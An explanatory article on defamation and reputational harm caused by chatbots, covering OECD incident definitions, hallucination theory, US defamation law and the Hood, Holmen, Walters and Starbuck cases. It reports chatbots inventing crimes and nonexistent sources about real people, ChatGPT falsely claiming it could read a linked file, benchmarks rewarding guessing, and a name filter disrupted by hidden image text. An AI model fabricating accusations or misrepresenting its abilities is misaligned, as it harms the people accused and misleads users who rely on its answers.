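# Reputational harm from AI and chatbot defamation

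## What reputational harm from AI is, and what a defamation claim must prove

Reputational harm is damage to how others regard a person or an organisation. Chatbots and AI search tools can cause it by giving false answers to questions about real people. Since 2023, people in several countries have complained that such a system falsely accused them of crimes, and some have sued its maker. Most of these suits are for defamation, the legal wrong of making a false statement to others that damages someone's reputation. Engineers call the underlying error a hallucination, which is a false statement that a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) presents as fact.

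An invented case helps distinguish the harm from the legal wrong. Joan Tillery, a bookkeeper in Ohio, testified years ago against an employer who had embezzled money from a charity. A shop owner considering her for a job asks a chatbot about her. The chatbot answers that Tillery was convicted of embezzlement and cites a local newspaper story that does not exist. The shop owner hires someone else.

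### The OECD's definitions and its monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, has tried to give governments a common vocabulary for such events. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out its working definitions. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

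- (a) injury or harm to people's health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that safeguard fundamental rights, workers' rights and intellectual property;
- (d) harm to the environment, to communities or to property.

An AI hazard is an event, including a near miss, that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. If the shop owner had looked up the court file and dismissed the chatbot's answer, Tillery's case would have been a near miss.

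The list doesn't mention reputation, but Perset and Aranda include it in their notes to the definition. They class harm to an individual's reputation as a breach of fundamental rights, under (c), and harm to an organisation's reputation as harm to property, under (d). The false claim of a conviction therefore falls under (c) for the harm to Tillery and (d) for the harm to her bookkeeping firm, even if one sentence damages both. "Use" includes intentional misuse, so someone who gets a system to produce a smear also causes an incident. The definition applies whether or not the system's maker was careless.

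In an annex, Perset and Aranda treat reputational harm as a separate type, alongside physical, psychological, economic and other harms, after reviewing more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments. The short entry is mostly about organisations. It cites standards that grade damage to an organisation's reputation or to public trust in it, such as ISO 26000, a social responsibility standard that grades impacts as "minor", "moderate" or "major". It mentions in only one sentence that individuals may suffer this harm too. The annex also uses reputational harm as its example of a harm that is hard to quantify, and its table of dimensions separates reversible from irreversible harms and one-off from cumulative ones. These distinctions matter a good deal for Tillery because the chatbot may give the next person the same answer, and she cannot find out who has asked.

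*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) left the definitions unchanged and built a reporting form around them. The form has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory criterion is harm type, which includes a "reputational" option covering both people and organisations, and separate options for property and fundamental rights. Submitters can tick several options, so the split in the definition has little effect on the form. An optional criterion on the size of the harm lists economic losses, deaths, injuries, the number of people affected and compensation, so loss of reputation would have to go under "other".

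The OECD also runs a public database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes over 150,000 news articles a day and passes on events that involve AI. A small OpenAI language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models classify each article separately, and an event takes the label that most of its articles received. A third model, o3-mini, then uses three articles from different outlets to write the entry's summary, harm type and severity. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. A "reputational" label therefore means that a language model identified reputational harm in press coverage, not that a court found it. The monitor also stops adding articles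 to an event after four days, so a judgment two years later would probably become a separate entry (the OECD plans to add court rulings). Tillery's case would appear only if a newspaper covered it.

### How a language model comes to accuse a real person

AI can damage a person's reputation in several ways, and *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) gives examples of three: fabrication, deliberate misuse by a person, and mistaken identity. Its case study of fabrication is Reuben Binns, an Oxford academic to whom an article attributed an apparently AI-generated quotation. Its example of misuse is the AI-generated images of Taylor Swift fans supporting Donald Trump that spread online in August and September 2024. Its example of mistaken identity is Jeffery Battle, who says Microsoft's AI search tool confused him with a convicted terrorist with a similar name. Fabrication and mistaken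 identity result from the way language models work.

A language model learns from a large amount of text which words tend to follow which, and it composes an answer by picking likely words one after another. It doesn't generally copy from any particular document. This works well for people who are written about often. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) gives the example of Richard Nixon's crimes, which a model can describe confidently and accurately. The model may have seen only two news reports about Tillery, or none. But when asked about a bookkeeper and an embezzlement trial, it still follows the pattern of similar text, in which the bookkeeper is usually guilty.

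Most people are closer to Tillery than to Nixon. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, notes that models often group rarely mentioned people into clusters with little to tell them apart, which limits recall of anything specific to one of them. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether 36 models recognised named people, giving credit only for specific facts that the question had not supplied. Eighty people listed as authors on the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's documentation for that model, scored at the same level as made-up names. If models don't recognise people who worked on one of the world's best-known AI systems, they are unlikely to recognise a bookkeeper in Ohio. It is somewhat reassuring that, on the paper's reading, the models were withholding recognition of these people rather than inventing biographies for them.

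When a model does answer, it can mix up two people. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests for this with pairs of similar scientists, such as Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold, where a single fact about an award or a university determines which one is meant. It also includes another 1,500 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. For a private person, the danger is being confused with someone better known who has a similar name. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss open model, found a version of this problem in their own checks. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the model consistently refused to give information about private individuals, but less reliably when the name was close to that of a notable public figure. The Keene case, over Google's AI search summaries, also concerns confused identities.

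A chatbot can also mix up two roles in one story, as happened to Tillery. Witnesses, victims, whistleblowers and defendants all appear in the same reports, near the same words for the crime. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped to expose a bribery scheme, complained in 2023 that ChatGPT had described him as one of the guilty parties.

The fake newspaper story has the same origin as the fake conviction. Real crime reports contain quotations and name their sources, so a good imitation does too. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* describes made-up quotations from reputable outlets, attached to made-up articles. Web access does not reliably prevent this. The Columbia Journalism Review gave AI search tools excerpts from real news stories and asked about them; according to Gizmodo's headline, the tools invented sources for about 60% of queries. Such falsehoods are hard for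 readers to spot. *AI Gossip* (2025), which argues that some chatbot falsehoods are best understood as gossip, points out that chatbots state them in an authoritative tone alongside facts the reader knows to be true. If the chatbot has Tillery's town and profession right, the shop owner has less reason to doubt the conviction.

### How often models make things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known theoretical account of why language models make false statements. Three of its four authors were at OpenAI, which has been sued over chatbot defamation. The paper argues that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid. For some facts, nobody can make that judgment without having seen the answer. For example, a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays.

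For facts of this patternless kind they define the singleton rate, *sr*: the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. They then prove that, with at least 99% probability, the error rate of a base model (one fresh from its first training on text) satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match those of its training data. Ordinary training on text tends to keep δ small. The intuition goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the share of things that appear only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed.

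In the paper's numerical example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The correction terms barely matter when the training set is large. With a billion examples and δ at zero, they lower the bound by about one percentage point. With only 100,000 examples, they lower it by more than 30 points, to below zero, so it no longer implies any hallucination.

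This result carries over only partly to false accusations. The theorem assumes that every candidate answer is equally likely to be right, which is roughly true of birthdays but not of criminal records, since most people don't have one. It gives a reason to expect errors about Tillery, but no reason to expect that those errors will involve a crime. It also counts a wrong birthday and a made-up conviction as one error each, a simplification that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *Innovation* (2026) shows that an earlier bound, published by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough relative to the pool of unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about how probabilities are spread.

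The theorem is about base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They argue that models still guess because benchmarks reward it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Web search reduces errors, but the scoring still rewards guessing when the search doesn't find the answer. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 90% sure.

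The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models similarly. At launch, its AA-Omniscience test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalised a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm's "hallucination rate" is the share on which it guessed. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate at 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

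A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% is wrong on 20% of all questions, not 50%. The questions test general knowledge, so the rates show how readily a model guesses but do not directly measure accusations against private people.

Few studies have measured those. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes closest, describing a manual check for "private person defamation" that the model's Swiss developers ran before release. They tried to get the model to confirm a lawsuit that never happened, and to write a partly correct biography that would identify a real private person. They tested it in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The model refused in the vast majority of cases. When it did answer, it mostly added disclaimers or produced nothing that a reader could reasonably tie to a real person. It almost always rejected the invented lawsuit except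 in Serbian, which the developers had chosen as a language with little training data. These results are encouraging, but the developers were testing their own model and published no counts.

How often a current chatbot would invent a crime for someone like Tillery remains unknown. Other work addresses related questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims from the news more than 28% of the time, but those claims were already in circulation. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) proposes a test in which residents ask a city's chatbot about fake scandals involving named politicians, from plagiarism to crime, but the test is only a design and concerns public figures. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia pages from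 memory and concluded that top benchmark scores do not imply reliable knowledge of obscure subjects.

### The elements of a defamation claim

In the United States, defamation is mostly state law, within limits the Supreme Court has drawn from the First Amendment. Details vary, but a plaintiff generally has to prove four things.

1. A false and defamatory statement of fact about the plaintiff. "A court convicted Joan Tillery of embezzlement" qualifies, because anyone can check it and it would lower her in the eyes of others. "Tillery is a mediocre bookkeeper" is probably opinion, for which she could not sue.
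2. Publication, meaning communication to at least one person other than the subject. The shop owner is enough. If Tillery had typed the question herself and nobody else had seen the answer, there would be no publication.
3. Fault on the defendant's part.
4. Harm, which the law sometimes presumes.

AI companies have contested even the elements of defamation that seem easy to prove. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over an answer ChatGPT gave a journalist. According to *Defamation in the AI Age*, an overview by the law firm Haynes Boone, OpenAI argued that the journalist did not and could not understand the statement as defamatory, and that ChatGPT's output is not publication. A defendant may also invoke Section 230, the US statute that protects online services from liability for information provided by others.

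Fault is the hardest element to apply to a machine, because no human at the company wrote the sentence about Tillery or even saw it. Tillery is a private person, so in most states she would have to show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public official or public figure has to show actual malice, a standard from the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't require spite.

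*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing law can cope, and relies on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh for the details. Courts have long allowed defamation claims over human mistakes in designing or operating machines, even where nobody intended to write the offending words. Volokh also draws on an old doctrine under which a person who learns that their own online post is defamatory can become liable for leaving it up. On that view, before Tillery complains she has to argue that the company built or tested its system carelessly, and the company would answer partly by pointing to checks like those on Apertus. If she tells the company which statement is false and the chatbot keeps repeating it, the company can no longer say that it didn't know.

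An accusation of crime is the standard example of defamation per se, a class of statements for which many states do not require separate proof of damage. Libel, which is defamation in writing or another lasting form, has traditionally worked the same way. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the law presumed injury from publication until the Supreme Court limited the damages states may award. The main limit dates from *Gertz v. Robert Welch* in 1974. On matters of public concern, a private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, but must prove actual malice to recover presumed or punitive damages.

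A person can therefore suffer reputational harm without having a valid claim. Suppose the chatbot's maker had tested it thoroughly, trained it to decline questions about private people, and never heard of Tillery before the shop owner asked about her. A jury could well find no negligence, and her claim would fail, even though she lost the job and the shop owner thinks she is a thief. This would still be an AI incident under the OECD's definition. Conversely, if the shop owner had read the answer and not believed it, Tillery might still have a claim in a state that presumes damage from an accusation of crime.

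### The stages of a lawsuit

A ruling establishes different things at different stages of a case. Tillery's suit would begin with a complaint setting out her allegations. The company would probably respond with a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end the case at the start. To decide that motion, the judge assumes that her factual allegations are true and asks whether they would add up to a valid claim. If she alleges that the company ignored three warnings, the judge proceeds as though it had. If the judge denies the motion, the case may continue, but none of her allegations has been proven. A dismissal wouldn't mean that her allegations were false, because even true allegations can fall short of a valid claim.

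Next the two sides gather evidence, such as chat logs, test records and sworn testimony from the shop owner. Either side can then move for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The judge grants it if the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that matters and the law favours the side that asked. At this stage Tillery can no longer rely on allegations alone. The law firm Benesch advises plaintiffs to document real-world effects early, and points to the Walters case, in which the journalist never republished ChatGPT's answer and Walters testified that he had suffered no actual damage. If Tillery's evidence does raise a real dispute, say over whether the shop owner turned her down because of the chatbot or because of her fees, the question goes to trial. The parties can also settle at any stage, and then no court decides whether the allegations were true.

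## Brian Hood, Arve Hjalmar Holmen and Mark Walters: false accusations by ChatGPT

### Brian Hood's threatened suit

In 2005 Brian Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, when he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported it, and the court proceedings lasted nearly a decade. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (Reuters, 2023) reported that members of the public had told him ChatGPT was naming him as a guilty party in the scandal. *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023) reported that ChatGPT said Hood had pleaded guilty to bribery and received a prison sentence. Hood told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that the supposed sentence was 30 months, and that some of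 the surrounding paragraphs gave the correct names, dates and places.

Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the formal letter that precedes a defamation suit in Australia, and demanded a correction. Hood said it was difficult even to work out which company to write to. OpenAI ignored the letter at first. After several reminders, it sent an aggressive reply that relied on a "tiny disclaimer" on its website.

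Hood never sued, but accounts of how the matter ended differ. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to block the false claims within Hood's 28-day deadline. Hood doesn't mention an agreement. He says that OpenAI corrected his role in the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message. That reduced the damages he could hope for, while a trial would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars. Hood's version fits the dates better, since Wilding (2024), of the University of Technology Sydney, says the reports that he had changed his mind appeared in February 2024. Wilding adds that Hood would have had difficulty fighting a US company from Australia and would have needed to prove that enough people had seen the answer to justify substantial damages. He also thinks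 that the publicity partly repaired Hood's reputation, though few people could count on that remedy.

### Name filters

The error message came from a crude filter that stops ChatGPT's answer when a listed name appears. In late 2024 users found more of these names. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that typing "Jonathan Turley" anywhere in a prompt ended the chat, and that "David Mayer" did so even when spelled backwards. Ars Technica's list also included Brian Hood, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

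Turley, an American law professor, has an obvious connection to the problem because ChatGPT made up a sexual harassment claim against him in 2023, citing a Washington Post article that did not exist. He told 404 Media that he had never sued OpenAI or heard from it. The other names are harder to explain. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, was listed because he asked OpenAI to delete his data. Zittrain, however, had made no complaint and did not know why his name was there. OpenAI said one of its tools had blocked the name David Mayer by mistake, and it removed the block.

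The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation against Hood, but it also stopped ChatGPT from telling anyone that he was the whistleblower, and it produced the same error for anyone who shared his name. It didn't cover OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models, so those products could still have repeated the falsehood. The filter also gave people a way to disrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, interrupted a session by hiding another filtered name, "David Mayer", in faint lettering in an image. The filter only helps people whose names OpenAI has added. ChatGPT answered normally when Ars Technica tried the name of Mark Walters, who was suing OpenAI at the time.

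### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third, and received a 21-year sentence. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but he does have three sons and come from Trondheim, where ChatGPT set the story. These details come from noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the Vienna-based privacy group filed on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025.

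Holmen would have struggled to sue for defamation, because he typed the question himself and noyb identifies nobody else who saw the answer. noyb argues only that the story could hurt him if it leaked in his home town. Data protection law doesn't require publication. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that Norway also applies, covers the processing of information about identifiable people. noyb relies on Article 5(1)(d), which requires whoever controls that processing to keep the data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb therefore does not have to show actual malice or a damaged reputation. Article 16 separately gives individuals a right to correction.

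Holmen complained to OpenAI directly and received what noyb calls a "template-answer". OpenAI warns in its terms that output may not accurately reflect "real people, places, or facts", and noyb treats this as an admission that the model cannot meet the accuracy requirement. A very similar warning helped OpenAI defeat Walters's claim in Georgia.

noyb infers from the false answer that OpenAI failed to take every reasonable step, but it doesn't identify a step OpenAI should have taken. It wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) until its answers about Holmen are accurate. It also asks for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggests a fine, which according to TechCrunch can reach 4% of global annual turnover. noyb accepts that ChatGPT may be less likely to repeat the story now that it can search the web, though the original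 conversation remains.

noyb wanted Norway to handle the case. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment normally takes the lead, and OpenAI has had a Dublin office since September 2023. noyb argued that the office mostly employed sales staff and had no real say over the model. This did not keep the case in Norway. By 30 June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority, according to noyb's case tracker, which still listed the complaint as pending 20 months after filing. An earlier complaint about ChatGPT's accuracy, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, went from Austria to the Irish regulator and was still pending after 19 months. Holmen therefore has no ruling on whether the answer broke the law.

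### Walters v. OpenAI: the exchange

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated American radio shows about gun rights. His lawsuit was apparently the first to allege that a chatbot had produced defamatory content, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). In its brief for summary judgment, OpenAI (2024) reconstructed the ChatGPT exchange at issue from chat logs and testimony.

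On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun rights group, sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun news site AmmoLand.com and sat on SAF's board, received a press release with a link to the complaint. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary.

He then opened a new chat, pasted in the complaint's web address and asked for a list of the accusations. The version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet access and answered that it could not read or retrieve documents. When Riehl pasted the address again by itself, ChatGPT produced a summary as though it had read the file, describing embezzlement by an unnamed SAF treasurer and chief financial officer. Riehl gave the address a third time and asked whether ChatGPT could read the document. It said yes and named Mark Walters as the defendant.

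Riehl had been friends with Walters for more than a decade and knew that he had never been SAF's treasurer. He asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT supplied one. It then produced the full text of the nonexistent complaint (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). Riehl looked up the case number, which belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked for news reports, ChatGPT answered that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He finally called Alan Gottlieb, the head of SAF and the supposed plaintiff, who told him that the whole thing was made up. This took about 90 minutes, and Riehl never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts but could not reproduce the error.

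Besides these messages in the chat, OpenAI had warned Riehl about errors when he logged in, in its terms of use, and in a line below the text box stating that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He also knew from experience that ChatGPT's answers could be "flat-out fictional".

The parties disagreed about whether Riehl had believed any of ChatGPT's summary. OpenAI stressed his testimony that he knew at once it was wrong. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoted other parts of the same deposition, in which Riehl said he had found the text "very convincing", was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters", and didn't know the accusation was false until he spoke to Gottlieb. His business partner also thought it could be true. The two accounts are compatible, because Riehl knew the answer did not describe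 the Ferguson complaint but suspected for a while that ChatGPT had found a different, real lawsuit. OpenAI acknowledged this testimony in a footnote and argued that no reasonable user would have drawn that conclusion.

### The judgment of 19 May 2025

OpenAI first moved to dismiss Walters's case. Judge Tracie Cason denied the motion on 11 January 2024 in a one-page order that gave no reasons (Cason, 2024, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*). At that stage she had to take Walters's allegations as true. Sixteen months later, with the evidence gathered, she granted OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds.

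Cason found that ChatGPT's statements about Walters had no defamatory meaning. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason applied this test to a reader in Riehl's position and, as Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* explains, allowed that reader "time for reflection". She relied on OpenAI's general warnings, ChatGPT's messages about the link and its own cutoff date, and the fact that Riehl had the real complaint and soon worked out the truth.

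Part of this reasoning is weak. Cason wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it", but people verify a statement because they take it as a claim of fact rather than a joke. Walters had also cited a Georgia decision, *Smith v. Stewart*, under which labelling a book as fiction does not protect it if readers could reasonably take a passage to describe real events. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not, but".

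The specific warnings help OpenAI much more than the general ones. A user who has just read that a program cannot open a file has good reason to distrust its summary of that file. The shop owner who asked about Joan Tillery, the invented bookkeeper, would have seen only the general disclaimer below the text box. Because Cason relied on both kinds of warning, the ruling doesn't settle whether a general disclaimer is enough. Quinn Emanuel considers the question open for users who don't know about hallucinations, and Robby Starbuck's suit against Google in Delaware raises it.

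Cason found that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault. Walters's lawyer argued that "a prudent man" would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, making OpenAI liable however much care it took. Georgia law required Walters to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered no evidence of this. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered no expert to contradict him.

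This is mostly a failure of proof, which a better-prepared plaintiff could avoid. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) reports that a clinic at New York University's law school had suggested a way to do so, urging Cason to ask whether OpenAI could have used a different design that would have prevented the output. Judging by the log, an obvious candidate is a model that kept refusing to summarise a file it could not open. Dori, a lawyer at Covington, notes that Cason instead cited the expert's view that Riehl's "Prompt Engineering techniques" and his decision to ignore warnings contributed to the false output. "Prompt Engineering" overstates what Riehl did, which was to paste in a link two more times and ask ChatGPT whether it could read it.

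Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and so had to prove actual malice. Walters objected that there had been no public controversy about embezzlement at SAF until ChatGPT invented one. The objection has some force, but even if it had succeeded, Walters would still have lacked evidence of negligence. To show actual malice, he argued that OpenAI's constant warnings proved it knew it was spreading falsehoods. Cason required awareness that this particular output was probably false, but nobody at OpenAI had seen it, and Walters hadn't told the company about the error before he sued. Under that standard, a public figure could hardly ever win a case over the first appearance of a falsehood, because no employee reads an answer before the user does.

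Walters could not recover damages. He agreed at his deposition that he was not claiming to have been harmed, and he had told friends about the "massive publicity" the case had brought him. He relied on the legal presumption that an accusation of crime causes harm, but according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, Cason treated his admission as rebutting that presumption. He also could not get punitive damages, because Georgia law requires a plaintiff to request a correction or retraction first. Walters argued that a request would have been futile because Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could not retract a finished chat.

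This is the most secure of the three grounds, but it has the least bearing on other cases, because a plaintiff who lost a job or a contract would not make Walters's admission, and asking for a correction takes very little effort. Cason's further point, that presumed damages would require actual malice because the accusation involved a matter of public concern, is more open to argument. Walters cited *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders*, in which the US Supreme Court declined to treat a false credit report sent to five subscribers as a matter of public concern, and ChatGPT had sent its accusation to only one person.

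OpenAI did not invoke Section 230 in its summary judgment brief. It argued about publication only in a footnote, and none of Cason's three grounds depends on that argument.

After the ruling, Walters's lawyer said they were "considering our options", but Walters does not appear to have appealed it. The one appeal on record, described in Law360's *Man Allegedly Defamed By ChatGPT Appeals Attorney Fee Ruling* (2023), concerned legal fees from OpenAI's abandoned attempt to move the case to federal court.

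### How far the ruling reaches

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks that Walters should have dropped the case as soon as he admitted he had suffered no damage. Goldman argues that the facts were so weak that the ruling offers only limited lessons about when the maker of a model might be liable. But if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, he writes, "this litigation genre is moot". He is also wary of judging negligence by industry practice, because OpenAI is big enough to set the standard that it then meets, while smaller companies may fall short of it.

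The Washington think tank American Enterprise Institute's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) defends the ruling, arguing that it gives AI companies reason to warn users and work on reducing errors. It also argues that journalists now have reason to check what a chatbot tells them, since a newspaper that prints a false accusation can be sued more easily than the chatbot's maker. Techdirt similarly argues that liability should fall on people who publish a chatbot's claims without checking them.

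This works reasonably well when the reader is a journalist. It would do little for Tillery, because the shop owner published nothing and just hired someone else, so she can sue only the chatbot's maker. The incentive to reduce errors also depends on which part of the ruling later courts follow. Warnings are easy to add, and if they alone defeat a claim, courts never have to examine how carefully the company built its model.

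It is unclear whether the Walters episode was an AI incident under the OECD's definitions, which require actual harm. If Riehl was never deceived, it was a near miss and therefore a hazard. His testimony, however, suggests that he suspected Walters, an old friend, of theft for up to an hour and a half. If so, "incident" seems the slightly better label, even though the harm was very small, because the OECD's working definition sets no minimum duration. As far as Holmen's reputation goes, his case was only a hazard unless someone else read the story and believed it. It would still count as an incident if the Irish regulator finds that OpenAI breached the GDPR, because the definition also covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

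## Robby Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

### The settlement with Meta

Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist in Tennessee who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. In August 2024, while he was targeting Harley-Davidson, one of its dealerships posted a screenshot of false claims about him from Meta's chatbot. He sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025 for more than $5 million, according to *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025). He alleged that the chatbot had falsely said he was at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021 and had pleaded guilty to a crime.

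Starbuck also alleged that Meta let the chatbot repeat these claims for months after he complained, and then removed his name from its written answers. This fix was about as crude as OpenAI's name filter. The chatbot still displayed news stories that named him, so users could ask follow-up questions about him. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised publicly and acknowledged that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

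Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025, so no court decided whether Meta was liable. Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations in its AI, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. The British magazine Attitude reports that Meta did not disclose whether it also paid him.

### The complaint against Google

Starbuck sued Google in the same court on 22 October 2025, asking for more than $15 million. Judge Meghan Adams assumed his allegations were true in order to rule on Google's motion to dismiss, but no court has found any of them to be true.

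According to *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Starbuck, 2025), Starbuck learned in December 2023 that Bard, Google's first public chatbot, was describing him as an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer and citing articles that did not exist. Bard also produced arguments for executing him. He posted about this on X, tagging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee, contacted him the same day to ask for details. In February 2024 he posted again, and a senior director working on Bard began following his account. Two days later Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help and had resigned from Google. By then Google had merged Bard into its newer chatbot, Gemini.

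Starbuck's lawyers sent Google formal letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and Google's legal support team confirmed receiving them. He is suing over 22 later outputs, produced between 14 August and 17 October. Many accuse him of sexual crimes, including against minors. Four place him at the Capitol riot. Others attribute to him a 2001 assault conviction, a career in pornography, and a guilty plea for shooting a man in the leg over a parking space. Starbuck alleges that all 22 are fabricated, and Google does not contend that any is true.

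The complaint attributes most of the outputs to Gemma, a Google model that developers can download, and most of the rest to Gemini. The supposed accusers' names kept changing, as one would expect if the models were making them up each time. The invented sources varied less, and one nonexistent *Rolling Stone* article appears in answers from both models.

A Google spokesperson said most of the allegations related to Bard hallucinations that the company had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. That doesn't fit the 22 outputs, which all date from 2025. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also treats Bard's answers as the ones at issue, but they are only background in the opinion.

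### Publication, damages and Delaware's low bar

On 24 July 2026, Adams rejected all of Google's arguments and let the whole case continue. Her opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams 2026) depends heavily on Delaware's rules for complaints. A Delaware judge asks whether it is "reasonably conceivable" that the plaintiff could win, which means possible rather than probable, and credits even vague allegations if they give the defendant notice of the claim. Federal courts require more, since a claim there must be plausible. Google argued that defamation suits must meet a higher standard, but Adams found no Delaware decision that clearly imposed one.

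Adams began with publication, which Google said Starbuck had not properly alleged. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that the company told the court he had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled. Mind Matters' *Does It Matter WHY a Chatbot Slanders You?* (2025), which is hostile to Google, quotes the company's motion, in which Google asked "who was at the keyboard" and whether the user was engaged in "adversarial testing". Starbuck's lawyer called this argument "victim blaming".

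Google's questions are reasonable. If Starbuck typed the prompts himself to collect evidence, the answers might not have reached anyone who could think less of him. The complaint attributes the queries of 15 August to an unidentified "third party" and doesn't specify who entered the prompts for most of the other outputs.

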